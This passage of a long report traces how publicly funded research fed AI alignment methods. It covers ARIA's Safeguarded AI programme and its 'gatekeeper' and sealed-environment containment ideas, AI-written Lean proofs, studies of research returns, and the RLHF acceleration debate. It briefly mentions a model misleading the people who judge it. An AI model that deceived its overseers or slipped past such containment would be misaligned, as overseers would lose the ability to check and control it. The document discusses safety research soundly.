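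One of the paper's examples shows how weak test evidence can be. A self-driving car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a test driver's intervention. The team writes that a car with such a record probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles, but ruling that rate out with 95% confidence would take about three million clean miles. Even then, other drivers might start to behave differently around the car.

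The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

Suppose a computer controls a water tank that holds 100 units. In the world model, at most 10 units flow in each hour, and an open drain removes 15. The specification is that the tank never overflows. At the start of each hour, the computer checks the level and opens the drain for that hour if the level is above 80. If the level starts the hour at 80 or below, it can rise to 90 at most, and if it starts above 80, it falls. A tank that starts below 90 therefore never goes above 90. This is a loop invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program. The proof contains no mistake, but it depends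 on the world model's limit of 10 units an hour. If a storm brings 40 units in an hour, a tank that starts at 80 will overflow.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating possible effects in the world model where feasible. For the tank, that means assuming a worse storm than any on record and paying for more drainage. This is much harder for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers.

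In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof about a model of the world guarantees little about the world itself, and that nobody has models of people or living organisms detailed enough to cover the most serious dangers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Dickson's essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, as the most substantial criticisms.

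Dickson also wrote that most advocates expect proofs to guarantee a failure rate of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't need this, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. He is right about the 2024 paper, which allows limits on probability as well as proofs. But his reply doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because such a limit, like a proof, holds only if the world model is right.

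### A British programme changes course

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

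In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had expected to choose no winner, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

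According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and moved its applications work towards cybersecurity. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that progress had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

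The new direction is closer to DARPA's helicopter project, which both Ammann and Dalrymple cite as evidence that verified software can resist attack. Kathleen Fisher, who led that project, now runs ARIA. In a July 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compared unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel. The idea is to let the AI write software inside a sealed environment and release the software only once it is proved to meet its requirements. The programme is due to end in 2027, so it is too early to judge its results. Even if it succeeds in verifying what an AI system produces, it will not have shown that the system itself is aligned.

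### Proofs written by AI

ARIA's investment in tools looks more promising because AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce. Two projects in 2026 translated famous mathematical proofs into the language of the proof assistant Lean.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Published human proof | 129 pages | About 15,000 pages |
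| Time taken by AI agents | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic used dozens of copies of its model Claude to prove the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that many agents can work in parallel. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, says two of its members built the platform with two other researchers.

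People gave occasional directions but wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. The proof also adapted public work from a project at Imperial College London. Claude finished the proof three years before the end of that project's UK research council grant, which runs until September 2029 according to PolyProof's *Fermat's Last Theorem*.

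The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 200,000 lines. At that rate, 13 million lines would take 1,300 person-years. This comparison is rough, because machine-written proofs are wordy and proving theorems differs from verifying a kernel, but the reduction in human effort is very large. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* also announced the translation of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry.

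Proofs that take little work to produce also change the old argument about who reads proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis trusted mathematicians who read and reuse each other's proofs. About 100 mathematicians built the classification of finite simple groups, yet Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, besides many minor errors. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses an alternative route.

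### What a checked proof leaves open

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that allowed a very short, false proof of the theorem. Lean's logic and its compiled code gave different results when they cut a piece out of the same text. Together, the results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, and Lean's list of the false proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so the bug doesn't affect it.

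Choosing what to prove is the larger problem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic could compare it automatically with the version in Lean's main public library. Most software has no such reference. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that turning what people informally want into specifications a computer can check is now the key challenge for software written by AI. Lahiri's suggestions range from tests that expose likely misunderstandings to full specifications.

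AI can help draft a specification, but someone still has to judge whether the draft is right. Ammann accepts that as proofs grow, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people inspect them. That inspection matters more as proofs become easier to produce, because a great deal of code can now be verified against a mistaken specification.

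### How strong the links are

| Later method | Earlier work | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Direct and indirect effects | Direct reuse of the definitions |
| Causal abstraction | Interventions on causal models | Direct reuse |
| Agents' incentive diagrams | Influence diagrams | Direct reuse, with causal meaning added |
| Adversarial training inside language models | Worst-case training on images | Direct reuse of the formulation, without the guarantees |
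| Classifiers around chatbots | Spam filters that expect disguises | Resemblance |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Program and network verification | Transmission through people, and reuse of the tools on software |
| AI-written proofs | Proof assistants with small kernels | Direct reuse |

A strong link to earlier research doesn't imply a large benefit for safety. Incentive diagrams descend directly from DARPA-funded work but have had little visible effect on how companies train chatbots. Companies rely on the classifiers every day, but these only resemble the spam research. Activation patching has both a clear link to earlier research and a practical use, and it arrived 19 years after Pearl published the formulas.

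Funding remains both public and private. Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker, paid for the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the body that advises the US government on science. Public money still supports the underlying mathematics, and neural network research now contributes methods to that field as well as borrowing from it. According to NSF's *From Neural Network Verification to General SMT Solving*, a grant of about $597,000 to the University of Illinois for 2026 to 2031 will use techniques developed for neural networks to improve general SMT solvers.

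## 1966–2026: Studies of whether basic research pays

The alignment methods that came from public science are a small set of successes, so they can't show how often publicly funded research turns out to be useful. Since the 1960s, officials, doctors and economists have tried to find out. The first studies traced successful technologies back to their origins. More recent ones compare research that received money with similar research that didn't.

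### Twenty weapons and 710 events

In July 1965 the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, ordered a study of whether the department's research had been worth the money. Critics had suggested that the Pentagon could cut its research budget and rely on work paid for by NASA and the NSF. Preliminary results appeared in 1966, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering issued the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969.

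Teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. They compared each one with the equipment it replaced, listed what was new, and traced the new parts back to "events", each of which was a new idea together with the work that first tested it. They described 710 events, about 91% of them in technology and 9% in science.

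Nearly all the science was directed research, meaning it was done to solve an assigned problem. Undirected research, done to extend knowledge, supplied 0.2% of the events, or one or two out of 710. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, had put the figure at 0.3% in a 1967 article in Science.

The executive summary also reports that the Pentagon had paid for more than 85% of the new science and technology. Between 1945 and 1963 it had spent about $10 billion on such work, while industry and other agencies had spent $6–7 billion, so its share of the results was well above its share of the spending. This answered the suggestion about NASA and the NSF, although one would expect research intended for weapons to be more useful for them.

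Many important scientific contributions came from people who were not the recognised experts, a finding more relevant to unfashionable subjects such as early reinforcement learning. When the Hindsight teams looked at a sample of these contributions, they found that colleagues had often disagreed about whether the approach was any good, and that the researcher had moved elsewhere and found new funding. Isenson concluded that every field needs several sources of funding.

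### Five innovations and a longer view

The small figure for undirected research alarmed the NSF, which mainly funds basic research. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, an early draft said plainly that recent undirected research had contributed very little. After the NSF and the White House science office expressed concern, the Pentagon changed the passage to emphasise that science had contributed most when it was directed at a need.

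The National Science Foundation also commissioned a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying molecules by trapping them in frozen gas). The researchers classed about 70% of the events behind these innovations as research without a mission. Such events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

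| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | NSF |
| Starting point | 20 military systems, each compared with its predecessor | Five new civilian technologies |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Test for research without a mission | Not clearly part of a programme that a mission agency coordinated | Done to gain knowledge, without special regard for its use |
| Share of events | 0.2% | About 70% |

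Critics of Hindsight mostly blamed its time window, which did affect the results. The teams ignored anything before 1945, and the final report warns against drawing conclusions about the long-term value of undirected research. Sherwin and Isenson did not dispute that such research was valuable on what they called the "50-year-or-more time scale".

The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the window explains. In TRACES, 70% of non-mission events and 38% of mission-oriented events had already happened 20 years before the innovation. Take 100 events, 70 of them non-mission, and suppose for simplicity that the other 30 were all mission-oriented. A study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 of the non-mission events and about 19 of the mission-oriented ones. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to about 53%, still far above 0.2%.

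Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two groups classified research. The Hindsight teams classified all eight important events they found in the transistor's history as directed research, because they happened at Bell Telephone Laboratories, a company laboratory with practical aims. Even a physicist there who was trying to understand how electrons behave in solids would have counted as doing directed research. The TRACES researchers classified research by motive, but each of their teams classified its own events, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's.

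Barto and Sutton's first project would probably count as directed research under Hindsight's rules because of its Air Force contract, but as non-mission research under the TRACES definition, based on Barto's account of it. Much of the work behind alignment methods, including Bellman's at RAND, could also be classified either way, so neither percentage can settle whether such work counts as a success for basic research.

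The results also depended on which technologies were studied. Improving a missile mostly takes better engineering, while the first machine of its kind is more likely to depend on recent science. The Hindsight teams also compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out everything that both relied on, such as Newton's laws. Sherwin and Isenson thought undirected science mostly reached engineers as this kind of shared knowledge, through general theories, textbooks and university courses.

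The results of a similar study of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, would also depend on how far back it looked. A 20-year window would include PPO, GPT-3 and the 2017 method for learning from human comparisons, all from company laboratories or OpenAI, along with trust region policy optimization, which had some military funding. It would exclude the Bradley–Terry model, temporal-difference learning and Williams's policy gradient. A 70-year window would include all of these and make public funding look much more important.

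Counting events also gives each one the same weight. The transistor's eight events make up about 1% of Hindsight's total, although computers and guidance systems came to depend on transistors. Hindsight's counts were at least fairly repeatable. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately and found much the same pattern of costs and funders, even though one examined almost 40% more events than the other.

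### Ten advances in medicine

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published the best-known medical study of this kind, which traced the research behind the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine of the previous 30 years. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), they and their consultants examined 4,000 articles and identified 2,500 as essential to these advances. They concluded that 62% of the key articles came from basic research, and that 41% of the essential articles reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

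Richard Smith, a medical editor, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific in 1987 and asked for bigger and better studies. Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat it and concluded in *From bedside to bench* (2010) that they could not do so from the published description. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* lists problems including uncertainty about whose opinions Comroe and Dripps had collected and what made an article "key".

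Grant and his colleagues then designed a method that others could repeat. They surveyed specialists to choose five advances in the intensive care of newborns, and used databases to trace the references back. They classed between 2% and 21% of the supporting research from about 17 years earlier as basic.

This doesn't refute the 62% figure, because the field, period and method were all different. A 17-year search could also miss older basic research, as Hindsight's did. The researchers warned against reading too much into their results. Their criticism of the original study is stronger than their replacement for it, since nobody can check a percentage without knowing how researchers chose what to count.

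The uncertainty mattered because the original study was influential. Grant and colleagues report that people cited it to argue for more funding for basic biomedical research. In Britain, the research councils' spending on basic research rose from £444 million in 1991–92 to £769 million in 1998–99, though Grant and colleagues accept that the study did not directly cause the increase.

### The tire tracks

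In 1995 a committee of the US National Research Council published a chart of how research had led to computer industries. Each field, such as graphics or networking, had parallel lines for university research, company research and products, with arrows where ideas or people moved between them. The lines looked like tyre marks, so the chart became known as the "tire tracks" diagram. Later committees revised it in 2003, 2012 and 2020.

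The chart is good evidence that ideas move in both directions between universities and companies, and that a field can take well over a decade to become an industry. It is poor evidence about returns because the committees chose fields that had already produced large markets, and because it doesn't show how much each line of research cost or what would have happened without that research.

The 2025 series on federal funding in Communications of the ACM, to which Barto contributed, relies on the same kind of evidence. The magazine's editors compiled it in response to cuts in research budgets, the same year the US administration asked Congress to reduce the NSF's budget by more than half. Editors who want to defend a budget have no reason to commission articles about grants that led nowhere, even if the individual histories can be accurate and most are by people who know the work well.

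### Why successes can't give a success rate

Suppose researchers trace 20 useful technologies and find that 14 began with undirected research and six with directed research. They report that 70% of useful technologies came from undirected research. That figure would be correct in either of the following cases.

| | Projects funded | Useful technologies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, undirected | 140 | 14 | 10% |
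| Case A, directed | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Case B, undirected | 1,400 | 14 | 1% |
| Case B, directed | 60 | 6 | 10% |

An undirected project is twice as likely to succeed as a directed one in case A, but only a tenth as likely in case B. Researchers who start from the 20 successes can't tell the two cases apart, because they never see the other projects. In the language of probability, they measure the share of successes that were undirected, while a funder needs to know the share of undirected projects that succeed:

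P(success | undirected) = P(undirected | success) × P(success) / P(undirected)

Tracing supplies only the first term on the right. Getting the other two requires counting all the projects, including the failures. Even the success rate isn't enough to decide between the two kinds of research, since research with a 1% chance of success can be a good investment if the success is valuable enough.

Isenson acknowledged in his final report that Hindsight had no control group and had not investigated research that nobody used. He argued that failure is hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but yielded a great deal of technology for other weapons.

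### Two public programmes that disappointed

Any fair count of public spending on AI should include two large programmes of the 1980s. One was the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1982 and which spent about $400 million over ten years. It aimed to build computers that would reason by logic, using many processors at once, and that people could eventually talk to in ordinary language.

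The researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy a special one, and handwritten logical rules were inadequate for everyday language. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who published a history of the programme in 2002, concluded that the programme failed to achieve the machine intelligence DARPA had promised. The Army's vehicle could follow a road slowly, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light.

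Strategic Computing supported some useful work, including early parallel computers and research at Carnegie Mellon University on a self-driving van, which a neural network later learned to steer by imitating a human driver. An auditor who compared the programme's results with its promises in 1990 would have called it a failure, but a historian tracing the origins of today's self-driving cars might call it a success.

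Both programmes aimed at specific products and had deadlines, so neither is strong evidence against long-term funding of basic research. They are better evidence that governments can choose the wrong technical approach and spend heavily on it. A history that credits DARPA with influence diagrams and the hacker-resistant helicopter but omits Strategic Computing overstates the agency's record as an investor.

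### Patents that rely on public research

In *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation*, Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019) examined every US patent granted to American inventors since 1926. They counted a patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, it acknowledged federal support, or it cited a patent or scientific paper that did. By this measure, 28.2% of patents granted in 2017 relied on federal research, slightly below the peak of 30.0% in 2011.

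Companies account for most of the increase since the 1970s in patents that rely on federal research, and start-ups rely on it more than other firms. Between 1976 and 2016, 34.6% of venture-backed companies' patents cited federally supported research, while 21.7% of all corporate patents relied on it. Patents that relied on federal research also seem to matter more. Corporate patents of this kind granted in 2010 received an average of 6.33 citations in the next five years, compared with 4.42 for other corporate patents granted that year.

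Fleming and colleagues included all patents, so their result doesn't depend on a few chosen successes. But their sample starts with inventions, so it can't show what share of federal grants led to one. A citation also doesn't prove that an invention needed the cited research, because the inventor may have cited the paper as background or may have been able to use a similar result from elsewhere. The team acknowledges that it did not estimate what companies would have invented without federal research, or how much private research the public money replaced.

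The measure can also be too low because it follows citations back only one step. If a company patented a way of training chatbots and cited only OpenAI's papers, the patent would not count as relying on federal research on temporal-difference learning, even if it used Sutton's equation. The measure also misses anything inventors learned from a textbook.

### Following the money forwards

Economists measure the effects of research by looking for cases where funding changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat found such cases at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. Reviewers score applications, and each institute then pays for its best-scoring ones until its money runs out. One application can be funded and another of similar quality rejected because the institute for the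 first one's disease had more money left that year.

The four economists compared research areas that had gained or lost money in this way and reported in 2019 that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 additional private-sector patents. About half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. This supports the idea that sponsors can't foresee who will use their research, and the evidence comes from a comparison with areas that got less money rather than from a history of successes.

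The method assumes that chance differences in funding are unrelated to a field's prospects. That is plausible for applications near the cut-off, but the result may not apply to projects that reviewers rated much higher or lower. Patents are only a rough measure of benefit, since many are worth little and some treatments don't need a patent.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens applied a similar idea to the whole economy in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, first issued in 2023. They picked out changes to US research budgets since the Second World War that Congress and presidents had made for reasons other than the state of the economy, such as the race to the Moon. They then tracked productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in the years after each change.

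Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in non-defence government research raised business productivity, though the gains took most of a decade to appear. They estimated a return of well over 100%, meaning that each extra dollar in the stock of useful public research raised yearly output by more than a dollar. They attributed at least a fifth of business productivity growth since the Second World War to government research.

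Research budgets have seldom changed by much, however, and several of the large changes came close together during the space race. Many other things can affect productivity over a decade, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the effects of research were separated from other influences in the 1960s.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear gain of the same kind from defence research, although defence agencies paid for much of the work behind alignment methods. The high average return on civilian research therefore does not show that military funding of foundational research paid off. Their finding does not rule out that the Air Force's funding of Barto and Sutton was worthwhile, because most defence research spending goes on developing particular weapons, and a few small mathematics projects would not show up in national statistics even if they were extremely valuable.

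### Does it help to give researchers more time?

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso asked in 2011 whether the terms of a grant affect what scientists discover. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds scientists for five years at a time, usually renews their funding at least once, and judges them on their work as a whole. If it does not renew, it keeps paying for a while so that the laboratory can adjust. NIH grants at the time typically ran for three to five years, paid for a particular project, and ended abruptly if reviewers turned down a renewal.

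The three economists compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the appointed scientists, and measured how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

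The institute chooses people it expects to do unusually well, which weakens the study. If its committees noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, some of the difference would have arisen without the appointment. An appointment also brings more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the effect was due to longer funding or tolerance of failure.

The results fit Barto's account of his early years. But the institute's scientists had strong records when it appointed them, whereas Barto and Sutton were only starting their careers. A funder who wanted to give the same freedom to researchers that early in their careers would have had much less evidence about whom to choose.

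## 2016–2026: The dispute over what this history implies for safety funding

Economists' estimates of the return on research don't show whether a funder who cares about AI safety should support general science or people who work on safety directly. Effective altruists, who look for the causes where extra money or work does the most good, have mostly favoured direct work because so few people were doing it. In 2017, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe.

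In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued that such figures miss a great deal of useful work by academics who don't call it AI safety. He published the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave it fourth prize for July 2020.

### Leech's formula

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. The share of their work that matters for long-term safety is

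SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make existing systems safe. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the share of short-term safety research that will also help people control far more advanced AI.

Leech then assumed that a unit of this academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed at advanced AI. He meant the discount to be harsh, and he also left out companies, other academic fields and professors' ability to train students. He was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable, but he had little confidence in his particular numbers. He told readers to substitute their own.

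Suppose, for illustration, that there are 90,000 researchers, C is 90%, S is 10%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. Then SR is 0.0045 + 0.01 = 1.45%, equivalent to about 1,300 people, or 260 after the discount. A round-up of AI safety research in 2019 included about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism movement. On these figures, academics in neighbouring fields would have done about 70% of the useful work.

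But SL multiplies both terms of the formula. If only 1% of short-term safety research helps with advanced AI, the figure of 260 people falls to 26. The large number of academics therefore matters only if a reasonable share of what they learn applies to advanced AI, which the formula can't show.

### The examples and the replies

To check his argument, Leech listed academic work that had already proved relevant to alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER and adversarial training. The list is a weak test because the 2013 and 2014 papers that introduced adversarial training for image networks came largely from Google, and TAMER only resembles the method that developers later used for chatbots. Leech also left out the Bradley–Terry model, temporal-difference learning and the policy gradient, which would have helped his case because RLHF reuses all three directly.

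The main reply came from a commenter who signed as Buck, almost certainly Buck Shlegeris. CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020* lists Shlegeris's essay on working on AI safety as that month's first-prize winner. He gave Leech's view about a 30% chance of being right, but thought it more likely that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on other problems seldom help with the hardest parts. He guessed that safety-focused researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. The example above would then require a discount of about 96% instead of 80%.

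Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had named nine academic contributions from two decades, then two from safety researchers in 2019 alone that Leech considered more important. Leech replied that the nine were only those he had happened to come across. He agreed that value would be a better measure than headcount and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field that way. He later said in summary that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

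Neither side had data on value, so the 80% and the 70% are both guesses. Another commenter, Vojta, thought that not having the right goal in mind might reduce useful work by 10% or by 98%. A further comment offered a way to reconcile the two positions. General research helps with every problem in a field by building up the field, but as the field grows it branches out, and less of the new work is relevant to any one problem. On this view, academic work could have contributed a great deal to alignment in the past and still be a poor way to make further progress.

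The division between "academic" and "focused" work also doesn't match the division between public and private money. Leech counted Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI with the effective altruists, although DARPA and an NSF fellowship had helped pay for its researchers' 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Even if Shlegeris was right about the 70%, some of the credit belongs to public funders.

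### Who writes safety papers now

Leech predicted that academics would do more safety research over time, and the number of papers supports his prediction. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, and a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety research based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
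| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the established safety groups. Among charities that fund safety research, Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers and the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most often acknowledged, in 10. The count did not include science agencies such as the NSF, so it doesn't show how much of the work public money supported.

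A broader definition gives much larger numbers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Georgetown University research group ETO, counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, counted 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon University, 588 from Tsinghua University and 326 from Microsoft.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests instead that AI companies increasingly do the work of making models safe themselves. Both can be true, because companies don't publish everything and conference papers are a poor measure of what developers use. The counts show that many more people now work on safety, but not whether Leech or Shlegeris was right about the value of that work.

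### Did RLHF mainly speed up AI?

One objection to funding foundational research for safety is that the research is dual use. The policy gradient helps train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but it also helps train models to solve harder mathematical problems. If a method speeds up the arrival of powerful AI more than it improves safety, funding it could do harm.

The best-documented dispute concerns RLHF. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments. He argued that the basic version had to work before anyone could study its deeper problems, such as a model that misleads the people judging it. He added that several more ambitious proposals need the same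 components, especially a reward learned from an overseer whose time is costly.

Christiano thought work on RLHF had only a small effect on capabilities. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

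Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's success had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, when the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, but compared it with total investment of $200–500 billion. That is an increase of 2–5%, which he thought might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks.

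The InstructGPT results strongly suggest that RLHF mattered commercially, since labellers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to one more than 100 times as large. But the smaller model had also been trained to imitate written answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF. By 2025 its commercial value was clear. In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, the safety researcher Adam Gleave pointed out that no law requires RLHF and that developers use it because they would be at a disadvantage without it. He offered this as a model for safety research, because developers adopt a technique most readily when it also improves their product.

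Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work can't have helped safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that a small early gain in capabilities can have large effects later because progress is exponential for a time.

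That is true of the level of capability but not of the date each level is reached. If capability doubles every year, a 2% gain brings every later milestone forward by about 10 days, however far away it is. The shift grows only if the gain also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investors, which is why Habryka's argument about ChatGPT is more worrying. Christiano's estimate seems reasonable for the algorithm alone but less convincing for ChatGPT, which the algorithm helped to create, because nobody knows how long the industry would otherwise have taken to make something as popular.

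### When an earlier discovery makes no difference

Several results in this history were discovered independently more than once, which suggests that they would have been found without any particular grant. The usual reply is that public money produced them sooner, but earlier discovery helps only if someone can use the result in the meantime.

If nobody had published the Bradley–Terry formula until Ford did in 1957, it would still have been available for 60 years before Christiano's team used it in 2017. The lack of neural networks that could learn to play Atari games held back their method, so getting the formula five years later would not have delayed alignment. Food researchers, whom the Department of Agriculture meant to help, would have gone without it for those five years.

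There was less room for delay in reinforcement learning. Barto and Sutton published their textbook in 1998, only 15 years before DeepMind described its Atari system, and by then researchers had spent two decades comparing and improving the methods. If the Air Force had not funded the project and the field had developed ten years later, RLHF might have come later too. The objection is therefore strong for a single formula that many people could have derived, but weaker for a research group that trains people and develops a field.

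### Science budgets or safety grants

Almost nobody who did the early work in this history was thinking about AI safety. If that work deserves credit, the lesson could be to give more to the NSF and similar agencies rather than to safety programmes in particular. Commenting on Leech's essay, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that most problems benefit from research in neighbouring fields, so such research makes AI safety less neglected than other causes only if safety benefits more than most problems do.

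Some general research also seems to help safety very little. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the list of research areas that Leech used, rated existing areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He gave research on how systems handle inputs unlike their training data 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing human extinction, and gave 3 to agent foundations, the theory of ideal reasoning and decision making. Critch called the scores entirely subjective, but they show that someone can accept Leech's list of relevant fields and still expect little from some of them.

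In most of the cases here, though, general research became an alignment method only after someone deliberately adapted it. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, had no use in chatbots until researchers who worried about misaligned objectives applied it to neural networks. *The role of academia in AI safety*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the adaptation itself requires experts in machine learning and that the problem will not be solved without academia.

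A comment on Leech's essay gives a better reason for separate safety grants. Progress on some parts of the problem can't make up for neglect of others. A system that resists every attack but pursues the wrong goal is still dangerous, and so is one with the right goal that anyone can subvert. General science funding follows scientific and commercial interest, which may leave one of these parts with too few researchers. Safety grants are most useful for work that no other field has a reason to do.

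### How long the foundations took

The last objection is that foundational research may arrive too late. For links that involve direct reuse, the table gives the lag in years between a result and its first use in an alignment method.

| Result | Date | Use in an alignment method | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman and Pearson's lemma | 1933 | Randomised smoothing, 2019 | 86 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 1952 | Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 65 |
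| Bellman equation | 1954 | Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 63 |
| Danskin's theorem | 1966 | Adversarial training, 2017 | 51 |
| Influence diagrams | 1976 | Agents' incentive diagrams, 2021 | 45 |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1984 | RLHF for language models, 2019 | 35 |
| Policy gradient | 1992 | Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 25 |
| Formulas for direct and indirect effects | 2001 | Tests of GPT-2's components, 2020 | 19 |
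| Preference-based reinforcement learning | 2011 | Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 6 |
| Trust region policy optimization | 2015 | Learning from human preferences, 2017 | 2 |

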